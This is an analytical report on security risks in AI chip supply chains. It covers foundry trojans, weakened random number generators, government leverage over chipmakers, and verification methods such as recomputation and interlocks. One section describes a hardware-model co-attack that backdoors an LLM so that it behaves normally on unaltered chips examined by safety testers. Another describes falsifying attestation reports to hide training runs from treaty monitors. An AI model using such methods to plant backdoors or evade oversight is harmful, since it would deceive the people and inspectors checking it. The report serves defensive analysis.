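An attacker's simplest goal is to stop the accelerator or make it unreliable. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a malicious foundry or supplier could make the circuits that multiply and add wear out early. The chip would pass the designer's tests and start making errors later. Becker and colleagues note that nobody can predict exactly when a chip altered to age quickly will fail. This would suit an attacker who wanted to raise a rival's costs, but not one who wanted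 to shut down a data center on a particular day. That would require a trigger, perhaps a secret value hidden in a user's request.

An altered chip that leaks keys could do more harm than one that stops working. Even a security chip that creates its own key after delivery would be exposed if an attacker had weakened its random number generator. The attacker could calculate the key without touching the chip again or receiving a secret message from it.

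With that key, the attacker could sign false reports about the accelerator's work. A trojan like A2 in the security chip's processor might let the attacker produce false reports without stealing the key. A program with full control of that processor could change the record of how much computing the accelerator had done, and the security chip would sign the false record with its genuine key.

The attacker would therefore do better to alter the security chip than the accelerator's arithmetic circuits. The security chip is smaller, so its layout is easier to understand, and changing a few bits in it can falsify everything it reports.

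### Why steering a model is harder

An attacker might also want to make an AI model give subtly bad advice or write insecure code, but this would be hard to do by altering the chip. An accelerator only multiplies, adds and moves numbers, and a small circuit has no simple way to recognize from those numbers that a model is writing code for a bank. The same numbers also mean something different in another model, and the foundry finishes the chip before most of the models that will run on it exist. Random errors would be easier to cause, but they would make the model worse in general without producing the behavior the attacker wants.

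Adding a certain list of numbers, called a vector, to a language model's internal calculations can steer its behavior. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) considers doing this with hardware alone. A trojan in the chip would have to store and apply a large amount of information about the desired behavior, and keeping only a few of the vector's numbers made the attack much weaker.

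A vector of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 128,000 bits. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so at 100 million transistors per square millimeter, the vector would fill a square roughly 90 micrometers wide. This is only about 0.001 percent of the area of a large accelerator die, but far larger than a single gate or the smallest details an infrared camera can show. The vector would also work on only one model.

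The attack in the 2026 paper therefore changes the model as well as the chip. The attacker edits the model beforehand to respond to a small signal. When the trojan detects its trigger, it adds that signal to the model's calculations once. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a similar attack on image classifiers, in which the hardware only has to compare a few bits.

Both attacks require access to the model, and *HAMLOCK* assumes that the attacker can read and change all its weights. TSMC would not normally have this access to its customers' models, although a company that adapts models to run on particular accelerators might. Someone who can edit the weights could also plant a backdoor without altering the chip. The altered chip mainly helps to hide the backdoor, because the edited model behaves normally on unaltered chips, where safety testers may examine it.

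### Cheaper ways to attack

*Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* considers a few disloyal employees a more likely threat than sabotage by a company itself. Thousands of engineers may have access to a chip's design during development. But a disloyal engineer at a foundry would usually have to change the masks or the process without colleagues noticing and then wait months for the chips, while other attacks take less skill and time.

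| Method | What the attacker needs | How the owner can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A mistake that nobody has fixed | Install a corrected version |
| Malicious firmware | The signing key, or help from someone who can use it | Restore clean firmware, if the chip still accepts it |
| Stolen attestation key | One copy of the key | Cancel the key and replace it or the chip |
| Bribed data-center worker | One willing person with the right access | Remove the worker and check the machines |
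| Foundry trojan | The layout, skilled engineers and control of part of production | Replace the chip |

An attacker with a firmware signing key can choose a target after the chips are in use, change the attack if it fails and perhaps delete the evidence afterwards. A foundry trojan is permanent, so if it doesn't work, the attacker has to wait for another batch, and every altered chip remains as evidence.

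Someone who only wants to steal a model may not need to break any encryption keys. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes an attack in which a person with physical access to a GPU reads the unencrypted data traveling between it and the rest of the computer, which was enough to extract entire models. An AI company that leaves this traffic unencrypted would gain more from encrypting it than from inspecting the transistors in chips made by TSMC.

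### When a foundry attack is worth its cost

An attacker could have more reason to alter security chips during manufacture if two rival states used them to verify a treaty on AI. The joint reviews and shared signing keys described earlier would, if they worked, stop most of the cheaper attacks. The attacker would also be a state, which could spend far more than a criminal and might have legal power over the foundry.

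Suppose one of the states hosted the fab that made the security chips. It could weaken their random number generators, then later calculate their keys and sign false reports about its own data centers. It would have to weaken the generators only once, since the flaw would survive every firmware update. The false reports could hide a training run, which might be worth billions of dollars or give the state a military advantage that is hard to value in money.

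Hiding a large training run would take many altered devices, though. If 10,000 devices had the trojan and inspectors examined one in every 1,000 devices at random, they would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of picking at least one altered device. The attack could then succeed only if the inspectors failed to recognize the trojan, so they would need to check the security chip's doping as well as its visible layout, even though that takes extra images.

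The same state might instead plant a trojan that could disable its rival's accelerators. It could probably use this only once, because the rival would investigate and replace the chips. One use might be enough at the start of a war, when a delay of a few months could matter more than keeping the method secret.

Even an honest mistake could damage the treaty. If inspectors found something like the ProASIC3's test interface in a monitoring chip, the states could disagree about whether it was a backdoor or an oversight, and the circuit alone might not settle the question. They could avoid some of these disputes by listing every test interface during the joint design review and agreeing to disable them permanently before the chips left the factory.

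## What can a government force a chip company to do?

A state that wanted to weaken a rival's security chips or cut off its supply of accelerators would usually need a chip company's help. Governments have four kinds of power over chip companies. They can stop a company's exports, take control of it, demand data or secret help from it, or make it build a certain feature into its chips. Export bans and takeovers threaten supply and soon become public, but secret help can go undiscovered for decades.

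| Power | United States | China | Taiwan | Netherlands and EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop exports | Export Control Reform Act | Export Control Law | Foreign Trade Act | EU Dual-Use Regulation |
| Take control | Military Selective Service Act, Defense Production Act | National Defense Mobilization Law | All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | Dutch Goods Availability Act |
| Demand data or secret help | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | National Intelligence Law | Communication Security and Surveillance Act | Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act |
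| Require a feature | Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Cybersecurity Law | Cyber Security Management Act | EU Cyber Resilience Act |

### Stopping exports

American export law has the longest reach. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license for a chip made abroad if the fab used certain American software, technology or machines. All leading-edge fabs do, so the department could stop TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020. If TSMC had refused, it would have risked losing its American machines and spare parts. The act also exempts most export decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. But the department can use the act only to forbid a sale, not to make a foundry accept an order.

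Congress can tighten these controls itself. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The US government currently allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technology and services that affect national security. Article 44 makes foreign companies liable for breaking it, and Article 48 allows China to take countermeasures against a state that abuses export controls. In practice, China's leverage comes mostly from factories and materials inside the country.

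Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic technology, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. EU rules cover exports from the EU, and member states can add their own controls, as the Netherlands does by requiring licenses for some of ASML's lithography machines. Neither Taiwan nor the EU has a general rule like the American one for chips made abroad.

### Taking control of a company

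In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress has granted that authority in narrow cases. Under the Military Selective Service Act, a president can place a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and can take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill it. The government must pay fair compensation. The act makes no exception for foreign owners, so it seems to apply to TSMC's fab in Phoenix as well as to Intel's. Under the Defense Production Act, a president can also block or undo a foreign company's purchase of an American one.

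China and Taiwan can both requisition private property during a national mobilization, though in Taiwan the president must first issue an emergency order. These powers would let a government seize a fab on its own territory, but not one abroad.

The Dutch government used a similar power in peacetime on Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Nexperia makes cheap, simple parts that carmakers use in enormous numbers. It produces many of its wafers in Europe but has packaged about 70 percent of its chips in Dongguan, China. Wingtech, a Chinese company, has owned Nexperia since 2019, and the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024.

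On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency. The order let the minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions about its assets, staff and operations for a year. The government said it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. The next day, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, at the request of some of the company's managers. The court later put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator's control.

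China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, in Dongguan. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's Chinese unit told employees they could ignore instructions from the Dutch head office, which then stopped sending wafers to the plant. China began to allow exports again in November, after talks with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19.

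Control of Nexperia remained in dispute. In September 2026, Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* reported that a court in Dongguan had frozen 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and another company. Nexperia is suing Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

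In November 2026 the Dutch Enterprise Chamber added new measures to protect Nexperia from its owner, Wingtech (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). It barred Wingtech from interfering in daily management and ordered it to withdraw certain claims before a Chinese court (Nieuws.nl, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*, 2026). The ruling caps penalties for disobedience at €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

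The court-appointed officials in charge of Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech claims the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but they deny proposing this, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The Dutch government therefore gained control of Nexperia's management but not of its factory in Dongguan. Dutch law could reach the company's directors and shares, but China controlled a production step that the Dutch side could not quickly replace. The US government also had influence. According to Dutch court documents, US officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to escape the American blacklist.

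### Demanding secret help

A court order under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can direct a telephone company, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" to help with surveillance and keep it secret. The government has to persuade a special court that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The act mainly covers surveillance inside the United States. It provides for help with surveillance of a particular target, so a judge probably could not use it to make Nvidia weaken every chip it sells. An order to sign altered firmware for one customer would fit the wording better.

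In 2016, American courts came close to deciding whether the government can force a company to write and sign software that weakens its own product. A judge in California used the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789, to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and a judge in New York rejected a similar request. The FBI then dropped the California case after finding another way into the phone, and no higher court settled the question.

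China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask them for the necessary help. The law requires the agencies to respect people's rights but not to get a court's approval. Chinese officials deny that it obliges companies to install backdoors. The text leaves open whether the law binds a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but the law clearly covers the parent's managers and engineers in China.

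Taiwan's wiretapping law requires telephone and postal companies to help, but does not mention foundries. The Dutch intelligence law can require someone who knows how data was encrypted to help decrypt it. Dutch agencies need a minister's permission to use the most intrusive methods, and an independent board usually reviews that permission in advance. Neither law gives a clear basis for secretly altering a chip.

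Sometimes a government doesn't need an order because it owns the company. Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the American and West German intelligence agencies, the CIA and BND, had bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million and hidden their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company then sold many customers machines whose encryption the US National Security Agency (NSA) could break.

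Most Crypto AG employees didn't know that the CIA and the BND owned the company. In 1977 it fired an engineer who had fixed a weakness in Syria's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company.

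The case is strong evidence that states can keep such a secret for decades. It also shows why a buyer should consider more than a supplier's stated home country. The weakness was part of the design, so comparing a machine with its official plans would not have revealed it. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, which suggests that the most suspicious governments protected themselves by avoiding them.

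### Requiring a feature in the chip

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products sold in the EU, including some security chips, wherever the maker is based. Most of its rules apply from December 2027, and it exempts products made only for defense or national security. China's Cybersecurity Law requires suppliers of network products to meet mandatory national standards and forbids them from installing malicious programs. Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act mostly covers government bodies and critical infrastructure.

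The United States is considering requiring location verification in exported AI chips, to catch smugglers who move them to China after a legal sale elsewhere. The original Chip Security Act, a bill senators introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement.

One way to check a location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the answer arrives after $t$ seconds, the distance $d$ between chip and server is therefore at most

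$$d \leq \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ km}.$$

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometers of that server. A smuggler can delay the signal but can't speed it up, so a chip in China could not seem to be next to a server in Singapore. But a smuggler who had copied the chip's key could answer from a computer in Singapore. The method also needs enough servers, because a slow network can make a chip that hasn't been smuggled look far away.

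The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the bill in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version allows up to a year and that signals from the chip are only one of several options. The Commerce Department could instead choose periodic inspections of the buyer's data center. Rehman objects that owners who knew when an inspection was coming could move the chips first. That is a reasonable criticism, although the department could make the visits unpredictable.

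The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

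Critics also fear that a tracking feature would give attackers a new way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’s Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It encrypted phone calls, but the government held a copy of each chip's key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The comparison is imperfect because Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the government out, but did not show that outsiders could listen in. A chip that only signs a number also reveals much less than a copied encryption key would. The critics would have a stronger case if the same firmware could receive commands to slow or stop the accelerator.

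The bill's chances improved sharply in late 2026, when supporters attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the text includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The defense bill was not yet law as of December 9.

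### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The proposal caused trouble for Nvidia long before any chip had to comply with it. On July 31, 2025, eleven weeks after the proposal was introduced, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed to meet American export limits. The agency invoked the Cybersecurity Law and two data protection laws. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk and submit evidence, but did not publish any evidence itself.

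Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a post the following week, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs had no kill switches or spyware and should never have them. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Beijing had an interest in making the accusation because it wanted to promote Chinese chips, and Nvidia had an interest in denying it because admitting any weakness would lose it sales. China's failure to publish evidence is a reason to doubt the accusation, but Nvidia's denial can't disprove it. In July 2026, Beijing also called the new American measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

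### Suspicion without proof

A long argument over American encryption standards shows how hard such doubts are to settle. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that computers use to create and check digital signatures. One coefficient of each curve was computed by putting a 20-byte number, called a seed, through a hash function. The NSA supplied the seeds and did not explain how it chose them.

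The hash function stopped the NSA from choosing a coefficient it liked. But the agency could have tried seed after seed until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. If one curve in a billion had such a weakness, the NSA would have needed about a billion attempts. Nobody found a weakness, though that didn't rule out one that only the NSA understood.

The usual story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves from a joke phrase. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an account that Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds so that NIST could show they were harmless, but could not remember the phrase. Some people saw this as one more reason for suspicion.

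The story was wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that its AI model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. The program tried each 20-byte output as a seed and rejected those that did not give a valid curve. The clock times fell in 1997 and 1998. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer, rewrote the method independently and got the same seeds.

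This makes a backdoor much less likely. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so someone who secretly tried each one as a starting value would probably not have found a one-in-a-billion weakness. The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) found no good explanation for the missing half. But a choice between two candidates gives an attacker very little freedom.

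Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people had reason to distrust the NSA because it had put a backdoor in another standard, Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST adopted that standard in 2006. It produces random numbers from two published points on a curve, $P$ and $Q$, and a secret number $s$. At each step it outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of $sQ$, then replaces $s$ with the horizontal coordinate of $sP$.

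Suppose the designer chose the points so that $P = eQ$ and kept $e$ secret. The output leaves out 16 bits of the coordinate, so the designer can find $sQ$ by trying 65,536 possibilities. Multiplying it by $e$ gives

$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,$$

which reveals the next value of $s$ and every number that follows. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they could not show that anyone had $e$. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 pointed to the NSA, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year.

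Another attacker later exploited the same design. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used the generator with its own value of $Q$. Researchers found that in 2012 someone had secretly replaced that value in Juniper's software, apparently to read customers' encrypted traffic.

For years, outsiders had little direct evidence of how the NSA had chosen either the seeds for the curves or the two points in Dual_EC_DRBG, though only the choice of seeds was innocent. The useful technical difference was that researchers could show exactly how a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would work but knew of none in the curves. A similar test for a chip would be to ask what an unexplained circuit or constant would let its designer do. Designers could avoid much of this suspicion by recording how they made each choice while they still remember.

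### What a second jurisdiction changes

A second jurisdiction protects best against secret orders that can't be carried out without help in both countries. A US court could order Intel to help with surveillance, but it would have much less power over a separate Korean company's engineers in South Korea. If the system compares the two companies' chips, or requires signatures from both countries to install firmware, the American order alone is not enough. Asking the Korean company for help would also reveal the order to more people.

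One country's law may forbid a company to obey another country's order. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, for instance, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without Beijing's approval. This would protect the data from an American order, but the Chinese government could still demand it.

This protection disappears if the two states work together. The United States and West Germany ran Crypto AG jointly, and a buyer who compared an American machine with a German one might have found the same kind of weakness in both. Aarne and Petrie would therefore divide responsibility between rival blocs rather than allies.

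Adding a jurisdiction can also make supply less secure. Nexperia's chips had to pass through both Europe and China, so a disruption in either place could stop supply. The risk is smaller if each country can carry out every step by itself. TSMC's Arizona fab does not yet meet that condition because it still relies on Taiwan for advanced packaging.

The parent company's home state is hard to exclude from control of a fab abroad. Taiwan can't send officials to seize TSMC's Phoenix fab, but it can give orders to the managers in Hsinchu who control the fab's budget, process and senior staff. It can also restrict the technology and spare parts that leave Taiwan. The United States has direct power over the building and the people in it, and could stop the staff from carrying out an order from Hsinchu. Nexperia's Chinese unit resisted its Dutch head office in much the same way, with Beijing's support.

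## Do several foundries protect a whole AI system?

Buying chips from several foundries protects an AI system only if an attacker would have to corrupt more than one company, and only if someone compares the chips' outputs. Rival foundries share many suppliers, so corrupting one shared supplier may be enough. Comparison is also difficult, because accelerators of different designs give slightly different answers even when nobody has tampered with them. Using several foundries can therefore add a lot of protection to a small security chip, but much less to the accelerator beside it.

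### What rival foundries share

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their most advanced lithography machines from ASML, the only company that sells them. Most of their customers design chips with software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, license circuit blocks from the same few companies, and buy high-bandwidth memory from the same three makers. Some of these suppliers could secretly change a chip, while others could do little more than cut off supply.

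| Shared supplier | Could it secretly alter a system with chips from two foundries? | Could it stop supply? |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's lithography machines | Unlikely, because they print whatever is on the mask, but a bad exposure could weaken a chip | Yes, by withholding machines, parts or service |
| Design software | Yes, by adding a circuit while turning code into a layout | Yes, by withdrawing licenses |
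| Licensed blocks | Yes, inside the block | Mainly for new designs |
| Memory makers | They could change or leak data, but not alter the processor | Yes |
| A shared packaging company | Yes, by adding or swapping a component | Yes |
| A shared chip designer | Yes, in the design or in later firmware | Yes |

ASML poses more of a security risk than its machines alone would, because it also sells software that foundries use to correct the shapes on masks, as do Synopsys and Siemens. This software routinely changes layouts. To plant the same trojan at two foundries, though, the software would have to recognize the same circuit in two different layouts.

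The shared designer is the most serious problem. If Nvidia ordered one GPU design from both TSMC and Samsung, any backdoor in the design would be in both versions, so comparing their outputs wouldn't reveal it. Buying from two designers doesn't solve the problem if both use the same foundry. TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, so comparing the two could reveal a backdoor added by one of the designers, but not one that TSMC added to both chips.

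### Programs that fail together

The best-known experiment on this kind of independence used software. Knight and Leveson reported it in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a missile-defense program that had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

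Of the 27 programs the students wrote, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

The students were told not to discuss the work, but they often made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Some supporters of the method objected to the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately.

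Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Five agent systems wrote the 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three that voted failed 131 times.

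But voting removed only some kinds of error. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three only 419 times, so voting worked well against mistakes that only one program made. Most of the remaining failures seem to come from many agents mistakenly using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

How far this applies to chips depends on why they fail. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, engineers generally accept that hardware parts wear out independently, but it doesn't follow that design faults in software are independent. Chips have design faults too, and two foundries making the same design will both reproduce them. Even physical failures can have a common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one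 vibration affected a system and both its backups.

An honest engineer at Samsung would not accidentally insert the trojan that a dishonest one had inserted at TSMC, so the tenfold excess of shared failures among the students' programs is weak evidence of how often sabotage would put the same trojan in both foundries' chips. But an attacker who learned that the two foundries' chips had to produce matching results would have a reason to corrupt both foundries, or a supplier they share.

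Nobody can measure this risk directly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. There is even less evidence about foundries, since nobody has publicly confirmed a foundry trojan.

### Adding a common cause to the example

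The earlier example gave each foundry a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. Suppose there is also a chance $c$ that a shared supplier compromises all the chips at once. If each foundry has a chance $p$ of being compromised and the chips from $k$ foundries must all agree, the chance of an undetected false result is

$$c+(1-c)p^k.$$

| Foundries whose chips must agree | No common cause | 0.1% common cause | 1% common cause |
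|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.1% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.35% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.11% | 1.01% |

A third foundry cuts the risk by a factor of 20 if there is no common cause. With a 1 percent chance of a common cause, it cuts the risk only from 1.25 to 1.01 percent, and adding more foundries cannot bring the risk below 1 percent. A buyer with two foundries would gain much more from reducing the chance of a common cause to 0.1 percent than from adding a third foundry. One way to do this might be to hire a second design team that uses different software and licensed blocks.

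A third foundry still helps keep the system running by majority vote. But the 1 percent chance of a common cause raises the chance of an undetected false result with three foundries too, from 0.725 to 1.72 percent.

### Why honest accelerators disagree

Security chips mostly do exact arithmetic, so two sound ones should give identical answers. Accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits, so rounding can make the result depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

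An accelerator may add thousands of numbers to produce one result, dividing the work among many circuits. The order of addition affects rounding, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that this order can change even on one machine, depending on how many users' requests it processes together. Results can also differ between chip designs. *Hawkeye* (2026) lists the rounding method, the treatment of numbers very close to zero and the order of addition among the unspecified details of matrix circuits such as Nvidia's. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words a language model chooses, after which the texts may diverge completely.

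*EigenAI* (2026) reports that, with the software fixed, GPUs of the same type always gave identical outputs, even on different machines. The outputs of Nvidia's A100 and H100 never matched each other, although the two chips share a designer and a foundry.

A buyer therefore has to choose between more independent chips and chips whose outputs can be compared exactly. If two foundries make the same Nvidia design, their chips' outputs should match to the last bit, so any mismatch would be suspicious, but the chips share a designer. Chips from two designers are more independent, but their outputs constantly differ for harmless reasons.

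Baker and colleagues discuss integer arithmetic, which would avoid this problem because adding whole numbers in a different order doesn't change the total. Developers would have to adapt their models to it. Without integer arithmetic, the comparison has to allow for small differences. Rounding had caused false alarms in an earlier study, so Knight and Leveson gave every student in their experiment the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision.

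Repeating a chip's work on slower chips can also be expensive. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 at twice the price. Repeating all the work of one $40,000 B300 would therefore take about seven Ascends, which cost $140,000. Repeating 1 percent of the work would take about $1,400 of Ascend hardware.

### Recomputing a sample

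Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, built a system for checking AI results on different hardware. The company that runs a model publishes a hash of the result, so it can't change the result later. A challenger can repeat the calculation. If the two results differ too much, the two sides divide the calculation into parts, find the first part on which they disagree and divide that again, until they reach a single operation. Then either the company proves that its answer is within the limits of normal rounding error, or a small committee repeats the operation and votes.

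The limit on acceptable differences is crucial. Yao and colleagues calculated one set of limits from the worst error that rounding could cause, and based another on measured differences between real GPUs. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. They then tried to change models' answers without exceeding the limits. No attack succeeded within the measured limits, but up to 2.4 percent of attacks on one language model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded within the calculated ones.

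The settings that made results repeatable slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent. Tracing a disagreement to one operation required the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computing as running the model once, on top of the original recomputation.

These results are encouraging but don't yet show that the method works across chips from rival makers, because all four types of GPU were Nvidia's. The tests also used 32-bit numbers, while large models usually run at 16 bits or fewer. Yao and colleagues think the method could work on Google's TPUs and other accelerators if someone first measured suitable limits for each. The checker also needs a copy of the model, which an AI company may not want to share.

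Sampling is good at finding frequent errors. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 random records has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the data center produces. But if a trojan falsified one result in a million, the checker would need to recompute about three million results for a 95 percent chance of finding one. A trojan that waited for a secret trigger and acted once would almost certainly escape detection. Recomputation would also miss a chip that leaked data without changing its results.

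Rival states also have to agree on where to do the recomputation. Scher and Thiergart call the need for computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order", because the facilities must not leak the models checked there.

### A security chip on the data path

In the strongest version of flexHEG, the security chip sits on the accelerator's data path, so Petrie and Aarne call it an interlock. Its designers need to know little about how the accelerator works inside. A different foundry could make the interlock, perhaps on an older process.

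The developer would declare which operations the accelerator was going to perform, and the interlock could repeat a random part of each. This can take very little computation. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, but checking one number in the answer takes only $n$. If $n$ is 10,000, the check needs one hundred-millionth of the work. If only one of the 100 million numbers in the answer is false, the check has a one in 100 million chance of finding it, so this method too works best against frequent errors.

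An interlock closer to the processor would monitor more of the processor's work, but would have to handle data faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computation it would take to encrypt the data at three positions on an Nvidia H100, as a share of the GPU's computing power.

| Position of the interlock | Data rate | Estimated cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the processor and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
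| On the fast links between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| On the connection toward the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

These are rough calculations, not measurements, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. The network card may be the easiest place to start, because a third party could replace it without redesigning the accelerator. Some network cards already encrypt data at up to 100 gigabytes per second. But data that travels only between nearby GPUs would not pass through an interlock there.

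Record-keeping is another burden. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the combined list of operations for 100,000 accelerators would grow by about a gigabyte per second, so the interlocks would have to summarize it continuously.

The interlock would also miss leaks through radio signals or power use, and its owner would have to trust the interlock itself. Several foundries could help most with that problem of trust, because the interlocks they made should give identical outputs, which a simple circuit could compare.

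### Network taps without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables between the data center and the outside world, which avoids the need for a security chip that both sides trust. Each message would pass through a gateway that rewrites the parts of the header where someone could hide information, evens out the message's timing, and hashes its contents. An auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation.

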